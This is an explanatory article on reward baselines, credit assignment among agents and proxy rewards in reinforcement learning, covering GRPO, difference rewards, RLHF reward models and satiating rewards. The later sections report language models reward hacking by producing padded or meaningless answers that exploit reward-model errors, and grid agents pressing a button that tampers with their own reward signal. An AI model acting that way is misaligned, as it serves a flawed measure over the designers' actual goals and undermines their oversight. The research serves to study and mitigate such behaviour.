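Xu and Ding used both GRPO and SPO to train Qwen3-8B, which could run Python code. Each batch had 2,048 answers. GRPO used 256 questions with eight answers each, and SPO used 2,048 questions with one answer each. The table gives average results on five sets of competition problems, with 32 answers per problem.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single answers | 48.1% | 55.7% | 56.0% |
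| Accuracy of the most common answer | 57.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |

Both methods rewarded the accuracy of single answers, and they were almost equal on that measure. GRPO was ahead on two of the five sets. SPO had a clear lead in majority votes, which neither method rewarded directly.

The baseline may not explain that lead, because SPO also sampled questions differently. It weighted each one by √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, so a question with a 50% success rate came up about twice as often as one with a 5% success rate. Like GRPO's division by the spread, this changes the objective, but in the opposite direction.

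In a smaller test on the 2025 AIME competition, Xu and Ding removed the question's record from SPO, and accuracy fell sharply. That version still subtracted the average of the whole batch as a baseline. This compared easy questions with hard ones, which made almost any answer to an easy question look good. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found no such loss with constant baselines. It attributes this to large batches, which average out the extra noise. Xu and Ding's smaller test had only 256 answers per batch.

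The model also did worse when the record started from scratch. Without eight initial answers per question to set v, training was unstable at first, and the model never fully caught up.

A method without groups can also save time when some answers take much longer than others. In Xu and Ding's simulation, GRPO took 486 seconds to collect 24 answers, because each group had to wait for its slowest answer. SPO took 112 seconds by starting 48 answers and keeping the first 24 to finish. But if slow attempts succeed more or less often than fast ones, dropping the slow ones biases the estimate of the model's success rate. It also leaves the model with fewer long solutions to learn from.

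### When options from different sets meet

Advantages can be used to rank answers within a group, but not across groups. An answer that scores 0.4 in a group averaging 0.2 has an advantage of +0.2, while one that scores 0.8 in a group averaging 0.9 has an advantage of −0.1. This is harmless when the model only has to choose between answers to the same question. But someone using advantages to pick the best answers from a mixed collection would choose the answer that scored 0.4 over the one that scored 0.8.

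People make the same kind of mistake. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which a total of 60 participants learned to choose between abstract symbols that won or lost money. The symbols always appeared in the same four pairs, each with one better symbol.

| Pair | Better symbol | Worse symbol |
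|---|---|---|
| Win €1 | 75% chance | 25% chance |
| Win 10 cents | 75% chance | 25% chance |
| Lose 10 cents | 25% chance | 75% chance |
| Lose €1 | 25% chance | 75% chance |

After the learning phase, the participants saw every pair of the eight symbols, including pairs they had never seen before, and picked the symbol in each pair that they thought was worth more. They got no feedback, so they had to rely on what they had already learned.

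The better 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse €1 symbol was worth 25 cents. Yet participants chose the 10-cent symbol in 71% of the pairings that included it, and the €1 symbol in 41%. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two. Similarly, they chose the better symbol from the 10-cent loss pair 56% of the time and the worse symbol from the 10-cent gain pair 42% of the time, although the first lost money on average and the second made money.

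Bavard and colleagues explain this with a model that rescales the outcomes in each pair, so that the good outcome counts as 1 and the bad one as 0. Winning 10 cents then counts as much as winning €1, and avoiding a loss counts as much as a win. The better symbol in every pair has a value of 0.75 and the worse one 0.25. Like GRPO, this model adjusts for both the typical reward and its range.

A model that mixed relative and absolute values about equally fitted the choices better than either kind of value alone. Absolute values predicted choices better in the first half of the learning phase, and relative values did so in the second half. The relative model also fitted better in the second experiment, where half of the learning trials showed what the other symbol would have paid.

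Relative values helped during the learning phase because they made a difference of a few cents as easy to learn as a difference of 50 cents. Participants whose choices fitted the relative model more closely picked the better symbol more often while learning (correlation 0.44), but did worse when choosing between symbols from different pairs (−0.64).

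## Comparing with what would have happened without the agent, and with its peers

When several agents produce one result together, a designer can reward each one with the team's score. But most of the variation in that score comes from what the other agents do, so each agent learns slowly from it.

Suppose ten robots can each enter a warehouse aisle or stay out. They get in each other's way, so with x robots in the aisle, each delivers 8 − x packages an hour. The team's score is x(8 − x), which is highest with four robots. The designer could give every robot the team's score as its reward, or give each robot a selfish reward that counts only its own packages. A third option is the *difference reward*, which is the team's score minus what it would have been if the robot had taken a default action, here staying out.

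| Robots in the aisle | Team reward | Selfish reward, per robot in the aisle | Difference reward, per robot in the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | −5 |

With four robots in the aisle, a fifth can deliver 3 packages by entering, so the selfish reward gives it a reason to enter. The other four then deliver one package fewer each, and the team's score falls from 16 to 15. Under the selfish reward, robots keep entering until there are seven and the score is 7. The difference reward subtracts the four packages the others lose, so the fifth robot would get 3 − 4 = −1 for entering and does better by staying out and getting 0.

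The team reward also favours staying out, by 16 to 15, but this difference is hard to detect in a large team. Suppose there are 50 such aisles, each with its own ten robots, and every robot's reward is the total for all 50 aisles. If each robot enters its aisle 40% of the time while learning, the total varies with a standard deviation of about 23 packages. In the difference reward, the other 49 aisles add the same amount to both scores and cancel, which leaves a standard deviation of about 3. A robot with the team reward needs over 100 times as many tries to compare its two options as well as a robot with the difference reward.

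### Why the difference reward keeps the team's goal

Let G be the team's score, aᵢ the action of agent i, a₋ᵢ the actions of all the others, and cᵢ the default action. The difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The second term doesn't contain aᵢ, so if the others' actions stay the same, changing aᵢ changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. An action that raises the agent's reward therefore also raises the team's score. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that this holds whatever default action the designer chooses.

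The guarantee covers changes by one agent at a time. A team can still get stuck in an arrangement that two agents could improve together but neither could improve alone.

### Crowded bars and faulty instruments

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) compared the three rewards in a larger congestion problem. Each week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x guests scored x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six guests. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

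Agents with the difference reward found this arrangement. In a typical example, they scored 13.05 after 2,000 weeks, compared with 6.01 for agents with the team reward. Agents with a selfish reward, which gave each agent an equal share of its own night's score, scored 3.25, and their scores got worse over time. The team reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but only after 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward took.

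An agent on the crowded night gets a selfish reward of almost zero, and would get about 0.31 by moving to a night with six guests. Its difference reward after moving would be −0.03, because a seventh guest slightly lowers that night's score. Its difference reward for staying is almost zero, so an agent given the difference reward has no reason to move.

The choice of default action affects how easily agents learn, even though it doesn't affect the goal. Tumer and Wolpert gave each agent one slightly inaccurate measuring device and let it decide whether to include the device in a group, aiming for the group's errors to average out. One version of the difference reward used a fixed default action, and another subtracted the average score over the agent's possible actions. The second did better, and with 1,000 agents its error was up to 20 times smaller than that of a simple search. With the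 fixed default, larger teams improved only about as much as agents choosing at random.

### When a network has to estimate the missing score

To compute a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for the team's score or a simulator that can replay the same moment, usually once per agent. The video game StarCraft offers neither. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, therefore trained a network, called a critic, to estimate Q(s,a), the team's future reward when the agents take the joint action a in state s. Their method, COMA, gives agent i the advantage

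Q(s,a) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s,(b,a₋ᵢ))

The sum covers every action b the agent could have taken, with each weighted by its probability πᵢ(b). Like the baselines for language models, the sum doesn't depend on the action the agent actually took, so it leaves the average update unchanged.

In four small battles, with 35 training runs each, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of the time. The same method with an ordinary state-value baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%.

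But COMA's first term also comes from the critic, so if the critic's errors differ between actions, the wrong action can look best. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argue that such a critic is hard to train because it is trained on its own estimates, which keep changing. Their method uses the reward the team actually received at each step, and a network estimates only the part to subtract. They argue that errors in this network don't bias the update, because the subtracted part doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

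That is correct for a single step, but the method adds up the differences over later steps, whose states depend on the agent's earlier actions. Suppose a firefighting agent can put out a small fire now and save one square. If it waits, that square burns, and the agent can then save three others. With step-by-step comparisons, acting now earns a difference reward of 1 and waiting earns 3, although more squares burn if the agent waits. Comparing the whole run with one in which the agent never acts removes the incentive to wait. All four squares would burn without the agent, so acting at once earns 4 and waiting earns 3.

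*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested step-by-step difference rewards in a simulator that can replay any moment with the same random events. Eight agents, a mix of hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fought fires on a 64 × 64 grid. The burn score measures how long squares burned, with a cap for each square. The table gives the average score over the middle half of eight runs.

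| Reward | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating squares in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replays | 20.9% |
| COMA-style credit from a learned critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other rewards in all eight matched pairs of runs, so any incentive to let fires grow did not outweigh its benefits here. The method depended on using the same random events in both replays. In a test under earlier rules, using different random events made the variance of the credit 934 times larger.

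The critics predicted the team's results well, explaining more than 90% of the variation, but the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The state of the fire predicts most of the outcome, so a critic can be accurate without learning what one crew contributed. Learned credit did worse than the team reward, even after Moghaddasi removed a limit that had caused half of the policies trained on learned credit to stop changing by the end of training.

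### Credit among language models

A team of language models that communicates only through recorded text is easier to replay than a battle or a fire. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, a method that goes back to a point in the record, replaces one message and lets the remaining agents finish. C3 does this for several alternative messages and compares each one's average result with that of the others, so it needs no critic.

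In the experiments, one agent in each pair was trained to write a plan and the other to solve the problem. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was 82.8% with C3, 74.5% when both agents received the same score for each attempt, and 69.3% with a critic. All three methods used eight runs per problem. C3 used them for two plans with four solutions each, while the others made eight independent attempts.

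Chen and colleagues also tested how accurately C3 assigns credit. C3 ranked alternative messages using four continuations of each, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new continuations. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs, and 0.73 between two references of this kind.

The method is exact, apart from sampling noise, only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. It isn't exact if an agent changes a website or database that the designer can't restore. Credit is also hard to estimate in long chains of agents. When Chen and colleagues split the continuations into halves and compared the two rankings of the opening message, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents but 0.01 with ten, mainly because the opening message then made little difference to the result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent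 Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review, notes that estimating such credit takes more computation as the record gets longer and contains more messages.

Leaving an agent out altogether takes less computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a Thinker, which reasons about a problem, and a Solver, which answers it. The Thinker's reward was based on their joint score minus the Solver's score when working alone. Compared with a shared reward under GRPO, this raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1 to 2.2 points for all four models tested. On a smaller set of competition problems, the effect ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. The method also used more computation than the shared reward in these comparisons, since it has to score the Solver's separate answers.

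Comparing a team's score with and without an agent measures the value of having that agent, which may differ from the value of a particular message. The difference reward can also be zero for agents that did useful work. In *s³* (2026), a team of language models succeeds if at least one agent finds the right answer. If two agents find it, removing either one doesn't change the outcome, so neither would get credit. In tasks that need several agents at once, an agent may achieve nothing until others join it. Moghaddasi describes a 2016 method, D++, that addresses this by adding imagined copies of an agent and measuring how the team's score changes.

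Individual credit is not always necessary. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents, all using the same network, and gave every agent the same advantage. Their average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The training used large batches, which average out some of the noise in a shared reward. A team reward can therefore work at this scale, though we can't tell from this result whether individual credit would have taught the agents faster.

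### Being ahead of others

A reward for doing better than one's peers also subtracts another score from the agent's own. Dubey and colleagues did not study this kind of social comparison. The subtraction is harmless when agents can't affect each other's results, as when they answer the same question separately. Otherwise, an agent can raise its reward by lowering the score it is compared with.

Suppose two agents have earned 60 points each, and either can fine the other. A fine takes 1 point from the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target. If the first agent's training reward is its lead over the second, fining the second raises that reward from 0 to 59 − 10 = 49, while their combined points fall from 120 to 69. If the reward is instead the agent's own points plus w times its lead, a fine changes it by 49w − 1, so even a small weight on the lead, anything above about 0.02, makes fining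 increase the reward. If both agents are rewarded only for their lead, their rewards always add up to zero, so nothing they do together can raise both rewards.

The fine comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, who studied agents that dislike inequality in either direction. With N agents, agent i learns from

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

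where the sums cover all the other agents j. The weight α penalises being behind, which the researchers call envy, and β penalises being ahead, which they call guilt. Since rewards arrive at different times, the comparisons use running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

Groups of five agents played two games in which they collected apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and an area picked bare never recovers. Agents that learned only from their own points did badly as a group in both games.

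With guilt, two of the five agents in Cleanup regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected many more apples. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because that creates apples for the others. But most of the group had to have this penalty, because agents without it could exploit those with it. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining other agents doesn't clean the river.

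In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt. A single envious agent could fine agents that picked too many apples and so keep the apples growing, but the fines wasted much of what the group gained. With envy weighted at α = 5, the value that worked best, an envious agent with 10 points facing another with 60 has a training reward of 10 − 5 × 50 = −240. Imposing a fine leaves them with 9 and 10 points and raises its reward to 4, although their total falls from 70 to 19. A second fine would leave them with 8 and −40 points and raise its reward to 8. Once it is ahead, further fines would only lower its reward, whereas an agent rewarded for its lead would gain from each fine.

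The inequality penalty helps largely because it is immediate, whereas overpicking rewards the agent at once and does its damage later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. They also tested a simpler game in which one agent started with twice as many apples as the other. An envious agent with the smaller supply pressed a button that destroyed the other's remaining apples, even though it gained none by doing so.

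The effect of a reward for relative standing also depends on what the agents compare. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) rewarded agents in Cleanup for having a better reputation than the rest of their group. This gave them a reason to compete at appearing helpful, which benefits the group if cleaning the river is the surest way to gain a good reputation. If damaging another agent's reputation were easier than improving one's own, the same reward would favour sabotage.

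## When the measured reward is only a proxy for the goal

A *proxy reward* is a measured reward that only approximates what the designer wants. Reputation is a proxy for helpfulness, and an agent may be able to improve its reputation without becoming more helpful. In the grid worlds and in mathematics, the reward counted what the designers wanted, food and right answers, so the agent only had to learn how to get them. Nobody can count helpful advice or good pictures as directly.

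### Rewards learned from human judgements

Developers therefore train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict people's judgements. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and if A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The language model then learns from the scores through PPO or a similar method, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting version.

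The scores contain mistakes. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that picked the preferred answer in only about 70% of new pairs. An agent is *reward hacking* when it raises its score by exploiting such mistakes instead of doing what the designer wants. When a user asked one of their models to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas, it wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling and gave no comparison. Another answered a request for slides about microchips in aerospace with a stream of impressive but meaningless technical phrases.

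### Subtraction keeps the mistake

Suppose the reward model gives a padded answer 5 points and a short, correct one 3, although people would prefer the short one. Subtracting 4 from both scores leaves 1 and −1, so the padded answer is still ahead by 2 points. Subtracting any other number that doesn't depend on the answer would leave the same gap.

The penalty for drifting doesn't alter this. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

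π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ)

Subtracting c from every score multiplies all of these numbers by e^(−c/τ), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* and found that subtracting a reference score for each question made no difference to how helpful their model became.

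Subtraction can still make learning less noisy, as a baseline does. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported large gains from it in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. They had the starting model answer each question five times, and subtracted the average score of those answers from the score of each new answer. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with those of ordinary PPO, and had three people vote whenever it declared a tie or its verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

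On about 100 prompts that tested harmlessness, the contrastive model won 32% of comparisons and lost 15%. On a similar number that tested helpfulness, it won 48% and lost 30%, although another table in the paper gives a wider lead. The figures for summaries (59% won, 13% tied and 31% lost) add up to 103%, so at least one of them is wrong. Two independent reward models also gave different estimates of the gain. On dialogue, one scored the contrastive model's answers higher than those of ordinary PPO 54% of the time, and the other did so 77% of the time.

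The subtraction may not be the only cause of these gains. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor that changed during training, and they stopped dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, a change they found improved results by itself. If the ordinary PPO runs kept the division, part of the gain came from dropping it.

They also argue that contrastive rewards give less weight to questions on which the reward model is unreliable. But the model's errors have this effect even when nothing is subtracted. Suppose the model should score good answers 1 and bad answers 0, but misjudges 10% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Good answers then average 0.9 and bad ones 0.2, so the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.5 from both averages gives 0.4 and −0.3, and the gap is still 0.7.

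### Flattening large gains

A curve centred on a reference answer can do more. Fu and colleagues replaced the score with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the starting model's answer to the same question. They call the method *Preference As Reward*, or PAR, because this number is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Margins of 0, 2 and 6 points become 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998. The first 2 points of improvement add 0.38 to the reward, and the next 4 add only 0.12.

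The curve always rises, so it can't reverse the order of two answers either. If the padded answer has the higher score, it still gets the higher reward. But the curve gives an extreme score little more reward than a good one, so the agent has less reason to give up anything else to reach it.

For example, suppose τ is 1. With raw scores, the model's preference for a margin of 2 over a margin of 0 grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its preference for a margin of 6 over a margin of 2 grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The curve shrinks all the gaps, so the designer can weaken the penalty until the first factor is 7.4 again. The second factor is then only 1.8.

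This helps because very high scores are often the least reliable. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted preferences with a separate language model's judgements. The two matched fairly well up to a predicted preference of about 0.8, or a margin of 1.4 points. Above that, higher predictions were a poor guide to quality.

The curve needs the reference to bend in the right place, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding the same number to the scores of every answer to a question leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Good answers to one question might score around 8 and good answers to another around −3. A curve fixed at zero would reward every answer to the first question as if it were excellent and hardly flatten the rewards for the second at all.

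### Which part does the work?

Wang and colleagues had used a related curve, log σ(r − r_ref). They called an answer "good" if a person would prefer it to the reference, and wanted the model to produce answers in proportion to π₀(y) · P(good)^(1/τ). Matching this to the formula for the best policy gives a reward of log P(good), which equals their curve under Bradley–Terry. The curve is nearly a straight line far below the reference, so improving a bad answer still raises the reward substantially, and it is almost flat far above the reference. Suppose two answers would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, and τ is 1. Relative to π₀, the best policy for raw scores raises the second answer's probability 10 times as much as the first's, while the best policy for the curve raises it 1.01 times as much.

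The logarithm is also useful for combining goals. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being harmless enough, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw reward scores from which these chances are calculated gives the two answers equal totals. Adding the logarithms of the chances is equivalent to multiplying the chances. If the two judgements are independent, the product is the chance that an answer is both helpful and harmless enough, which is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second.

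To train for helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each question. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal as the reference. They judged quality with a larger reward model that the agent never trained on, and with a separate language model. Under both judges, agents trained on the curved reward won more often than agents trained on the raw score, at every distance from the starting model. They also relied less on two shortcuts: writing everything as a list and telling people to see a doctor or another professional.

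In their ablation on helpfulness, results improved only when the comparison and the curve were used together. The comparison alone changed nothing, and the curve without a reference made results worse than the raw score did.

Fu and colleagues tested more alternatives, using PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model. The table gives results after one pass through the training data. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the answers, and the win rates are adjusted for answer length.

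| Training reward | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench conversation score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Minus running average, divided by spread | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Limited to one standard deviation around running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled using lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| log σ, centred on 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 |
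| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Subtracting the running average did nothing to prevent reward hacking. Limiting scores to a band around that average also failed, probably because the band rises with the agent's scores, so the agent can always gain a little more.

The rescaled score did almost as well as PAR, although it has no bend and no reference answer. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making the reward smaller. The penalty for drifting, which had a coefficient of only 0.005, has more effect when the reward runs from 0 to 1 than when it runs over many points. In a separate test with raw scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. A raw-score agent with a well-chosen penalty would have been a stronger baseline.

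The gap between the methods widened during a second pass through the data, when the win rate of the agent with rescaled scores declined while PAR's stayed high. Centring also mattered, since an uncentred curve, σ(r), did much worse than PAR with a single reference answer. Using ten references instead of one made little difference.

### Where PAR helps less

Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with raw scores on four base models, using a second set of conversations and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO with raw scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, while both stayed stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B showed no clear reward hacking with either reward. To check the judge, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of answers from PAR training on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the trained model's answers 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

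PAR made less difference under GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same question. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. With Qwen3-4B, the win rate ended slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%). Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps mainly by stabilising the network that PPO trains to predict rewards, which GRPO doesn't have.

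Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the group's spread, which stretches the flattened rewards out again. If a group has two answers with margins of 4 and 6, PAR gives them rewards of 0.982 and 0.998, but their advantages are still −1 and +1, the same as with raw scores. PAR still has some effect in a more varied group. For margins of 0, 2 and 6, it reduces the difference in advantage between the best two answers from 1.60 to 0.55.

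Even under PPO, PAR did little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training before quality fell. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the recorded choices without a reward model, often did as well or better, with a win rate of about 74% on Llama3.1-8B.

### Asking which of two answers is better

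A judge can also compare the agent's answers with each other. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that turns written descriptions into images. The model makes eight images for each description, and a judge network compares every pair. An image's reward is its *win rate*, the share of the other seven that it beats. The rest of the training is ordinary GRPO.

Similar images often get very close scores, so GRPO exaggerates the differences when it divides by the spread. With one popular scoring model, images became unnaturally dark as their scores rose. With another, they became badly oversaturated after about 160 training steps.

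Win rates limit the advantage an outlier can receive. With raw scores, an image that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65. The top image in a full ranking of eight gets only 1.53, however large its lead. This is a more convincing explanation of why win rates help than the one from Wang, Li and colleagues, who argue that win rates are more spread out than scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation in either case, so the advantages end up equally spread out. Even eight nearly identical images would have win rates from 0 to 1 if the judge ranked them consistently.

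An ablation changed only the form of the reward, by converting the original model's scores into win rates. The full method also replaced the scoring model with one trained to compare images in pairs. The first measure in the table is the share of requested details that appear in the image, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second is an older test of whether images show the right objects, and the third is a separate model's rating of how attractive the images are.

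| Training reward | Requested details | Right objects | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
| Scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| Same scores, as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

On the first measure, the full method gained 5.8 points over using scores directly. Only 0.7 of that came from turning scores into win rates, and the other 5.1 came with the new judge. On the second measure, win rates accounted for 0.9 of the 3.3 points gained. Their clearest benefit was that the drift towards dark images was much weaker, even with the original scoring model.

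Gemini's judgements matched the majority of five human raters on 83% of 400 sampled details, so a gain of 5.8 points is more persuasive than one of 0.7. The method also tolerated random errors in the judgements. When the researchers reversed 10% of them at random, the result on the first measure fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a judge consistently biased towards darker images would give them higher win rates at every step.

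Comparing every pair takes more computation. Calculating the rewards for each training step took 7 seconds instead of 3 with eight images per description, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with sixteen.

### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

All of these agents still try to get as much reward as they can. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the designer doesn't know how the proxy relates to the real goal, since the policy with the highest measured reward may serve that goal poorly. They propose agents that instead aim for an average total reward equal to a chosen number.

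Aiming for an exact average differs from using an aspiration level, which is a yardstick for an agent that maximises, and from asking for *at least* a certain amount. An agent told to deliver at least 10 packages can still deliver as many as possible, because 100 is also at least 10. If an agent aims for an average of exactly 10, and one action would deliver 14 packages and another 4, it takes the first with a probability of 0.6 and the second with a probability of 0.4, rather than always taking the first.

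When a task has several steps, the agent has to work out what to aim for at each one. Aiming for a fixed share of what is possible doesn't work, because the shares multiply. An agent that aims for half of the maximum at each of two successive choices can end up with a quarter. Subtracting what the agent has already received from its target can also fail, because luck can make the remainder impossible to hit. If it is aiming for 10 and immediately receives 12, it would have to lose 2, which may be impossible. Heitzig's group therefore tried rescaling the target at every step, so that it always lies between the lowest and highest totals still within reach.

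In early experiments, agents using versions of Q-learning and DQN did reasonably well in repeated bandit tasks but often missed their targets in more complex ones. Simple subtraction was usually more reliable than rescaling, which depends on accurate estimates. An agent with a target of 10 has to know how much each action is worth, while a maximising agent only needs to know which action is best. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the target looked hard to reach and the agents chose the same actions as a maximiser would.

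It helped to train the estimates of the lowest and highest totals separately before using them. After a million steps, rescaling caught up with subtraction in two of the tasks, but it still did poorly in a simple grid.

Even a perfect target-seeker could reach its target amount of proxy reward by hacking. If the target were an average of 10, it could also deliver nothing half of the time and 20 the other half. Many policies reach the same average, so a designer could choose the safest of them, but would need a separate measure of safety.

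A method from 2024 sets a target for each state, with a different purpose. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, use targets to decide how much a DQN agent should explore. The designer sets one target G for the whole episode, and the target in state s is

βG + (1 − β) max Q(s,a)

where β is the fraction by which the agent's average over recent episodes falls short of G. In a task where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, G was 195. If the recent average is 97.5, β is 0.5, and in a state where the best action has a value of 60, the target is 127.5. No action reaches it, so the agent explores. Once the average reaches 195, β is zero, the target equals the value of the best action, and the agent mostly takes that action.

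Over 100 simulations, the agent learned pole balancing faster than DQN with random exploration, with or without a curiosity bonus. It also did better in a branching maze with 49 endpoints, only one of which gave a reward, and its advantage was larger when that endpoint was hard to reach. Both tasks reward exactly what the designer wants, so these results are about exploration. The method does not protect against a faulty proxy, because an agent that has met its target still favours the highest-valued action.

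### Rewards that satiate

Another idea is to reward the agent for relieving needs, as eating relieves hunger. This reward is limited because an agent can't relieve more need than it has. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this limit keeps agents from exploiting the reward.

The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid called DoorKey, or do something similar in a second grid, KeyCorridor. The task itself gave a reward only for success, and more for faster success. Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h ran from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. The extra reward was the fall in

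D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

This is close to potential-based shaping, with −D as the potential. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the starting value of D minus its final value. D starts at 0.75 and can't fall below zero, so the agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs, whatever it does.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that tampered with this signal by setting all three needs to zero. The table shows how many agents learned the task with PPO. "Rescaled" means that PPO divided the advantages in each batch by their spread.

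| Task, growth of needs per step, advantages | Solved without tampering available | Solved with tampering available |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, rescaled | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160, not rescaled | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, rescaled | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, not rescaled | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, rescaled | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents failed even though they could have earned more reward by solving the task. An episode that doesn't solve the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. On all 200 layouts of each grid that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by tampering once or twice and then solving the task. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7, so they did badly even by their own reward.

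The trained agents pressed the tamper button on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19–27% when they grew fast, while an agent acting at random would press it on 14%. Their other actions were also close to random. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and they usually wandered until time ran out.

Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that occasional random presses already earn almost all of the 0.75. The trained agents collected 93–96% of it. Each press gives a reward at once, while the goal gives one only rarely, so these rewards do little to move PPO away from random behaviour. Most of the agents reached the goal at least once by chance but never learned to repeat it.

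A large enough penalty for tampering solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per button press, 3 of 20 agents learned DoorKey, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. At the higher penalty, 7 of the 20 still pressed the button at least once per episode on average, but they also solved the task. However, designers can only penalize loopholes they know about.

The satiating reward clearly helped when the agents couldn't tamper. With rescaled advantages, all 20 agents learned DoorKey when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but only 11 of 20 learned it from the task's own reward. The benefit came from rewarding agents for picking up the key and opening the door, which Metoyer had chosen as useful steps. Agents whose needs never grew back learned at least as fast. When the only need was to see new views, a simple novelty bonus worked better.

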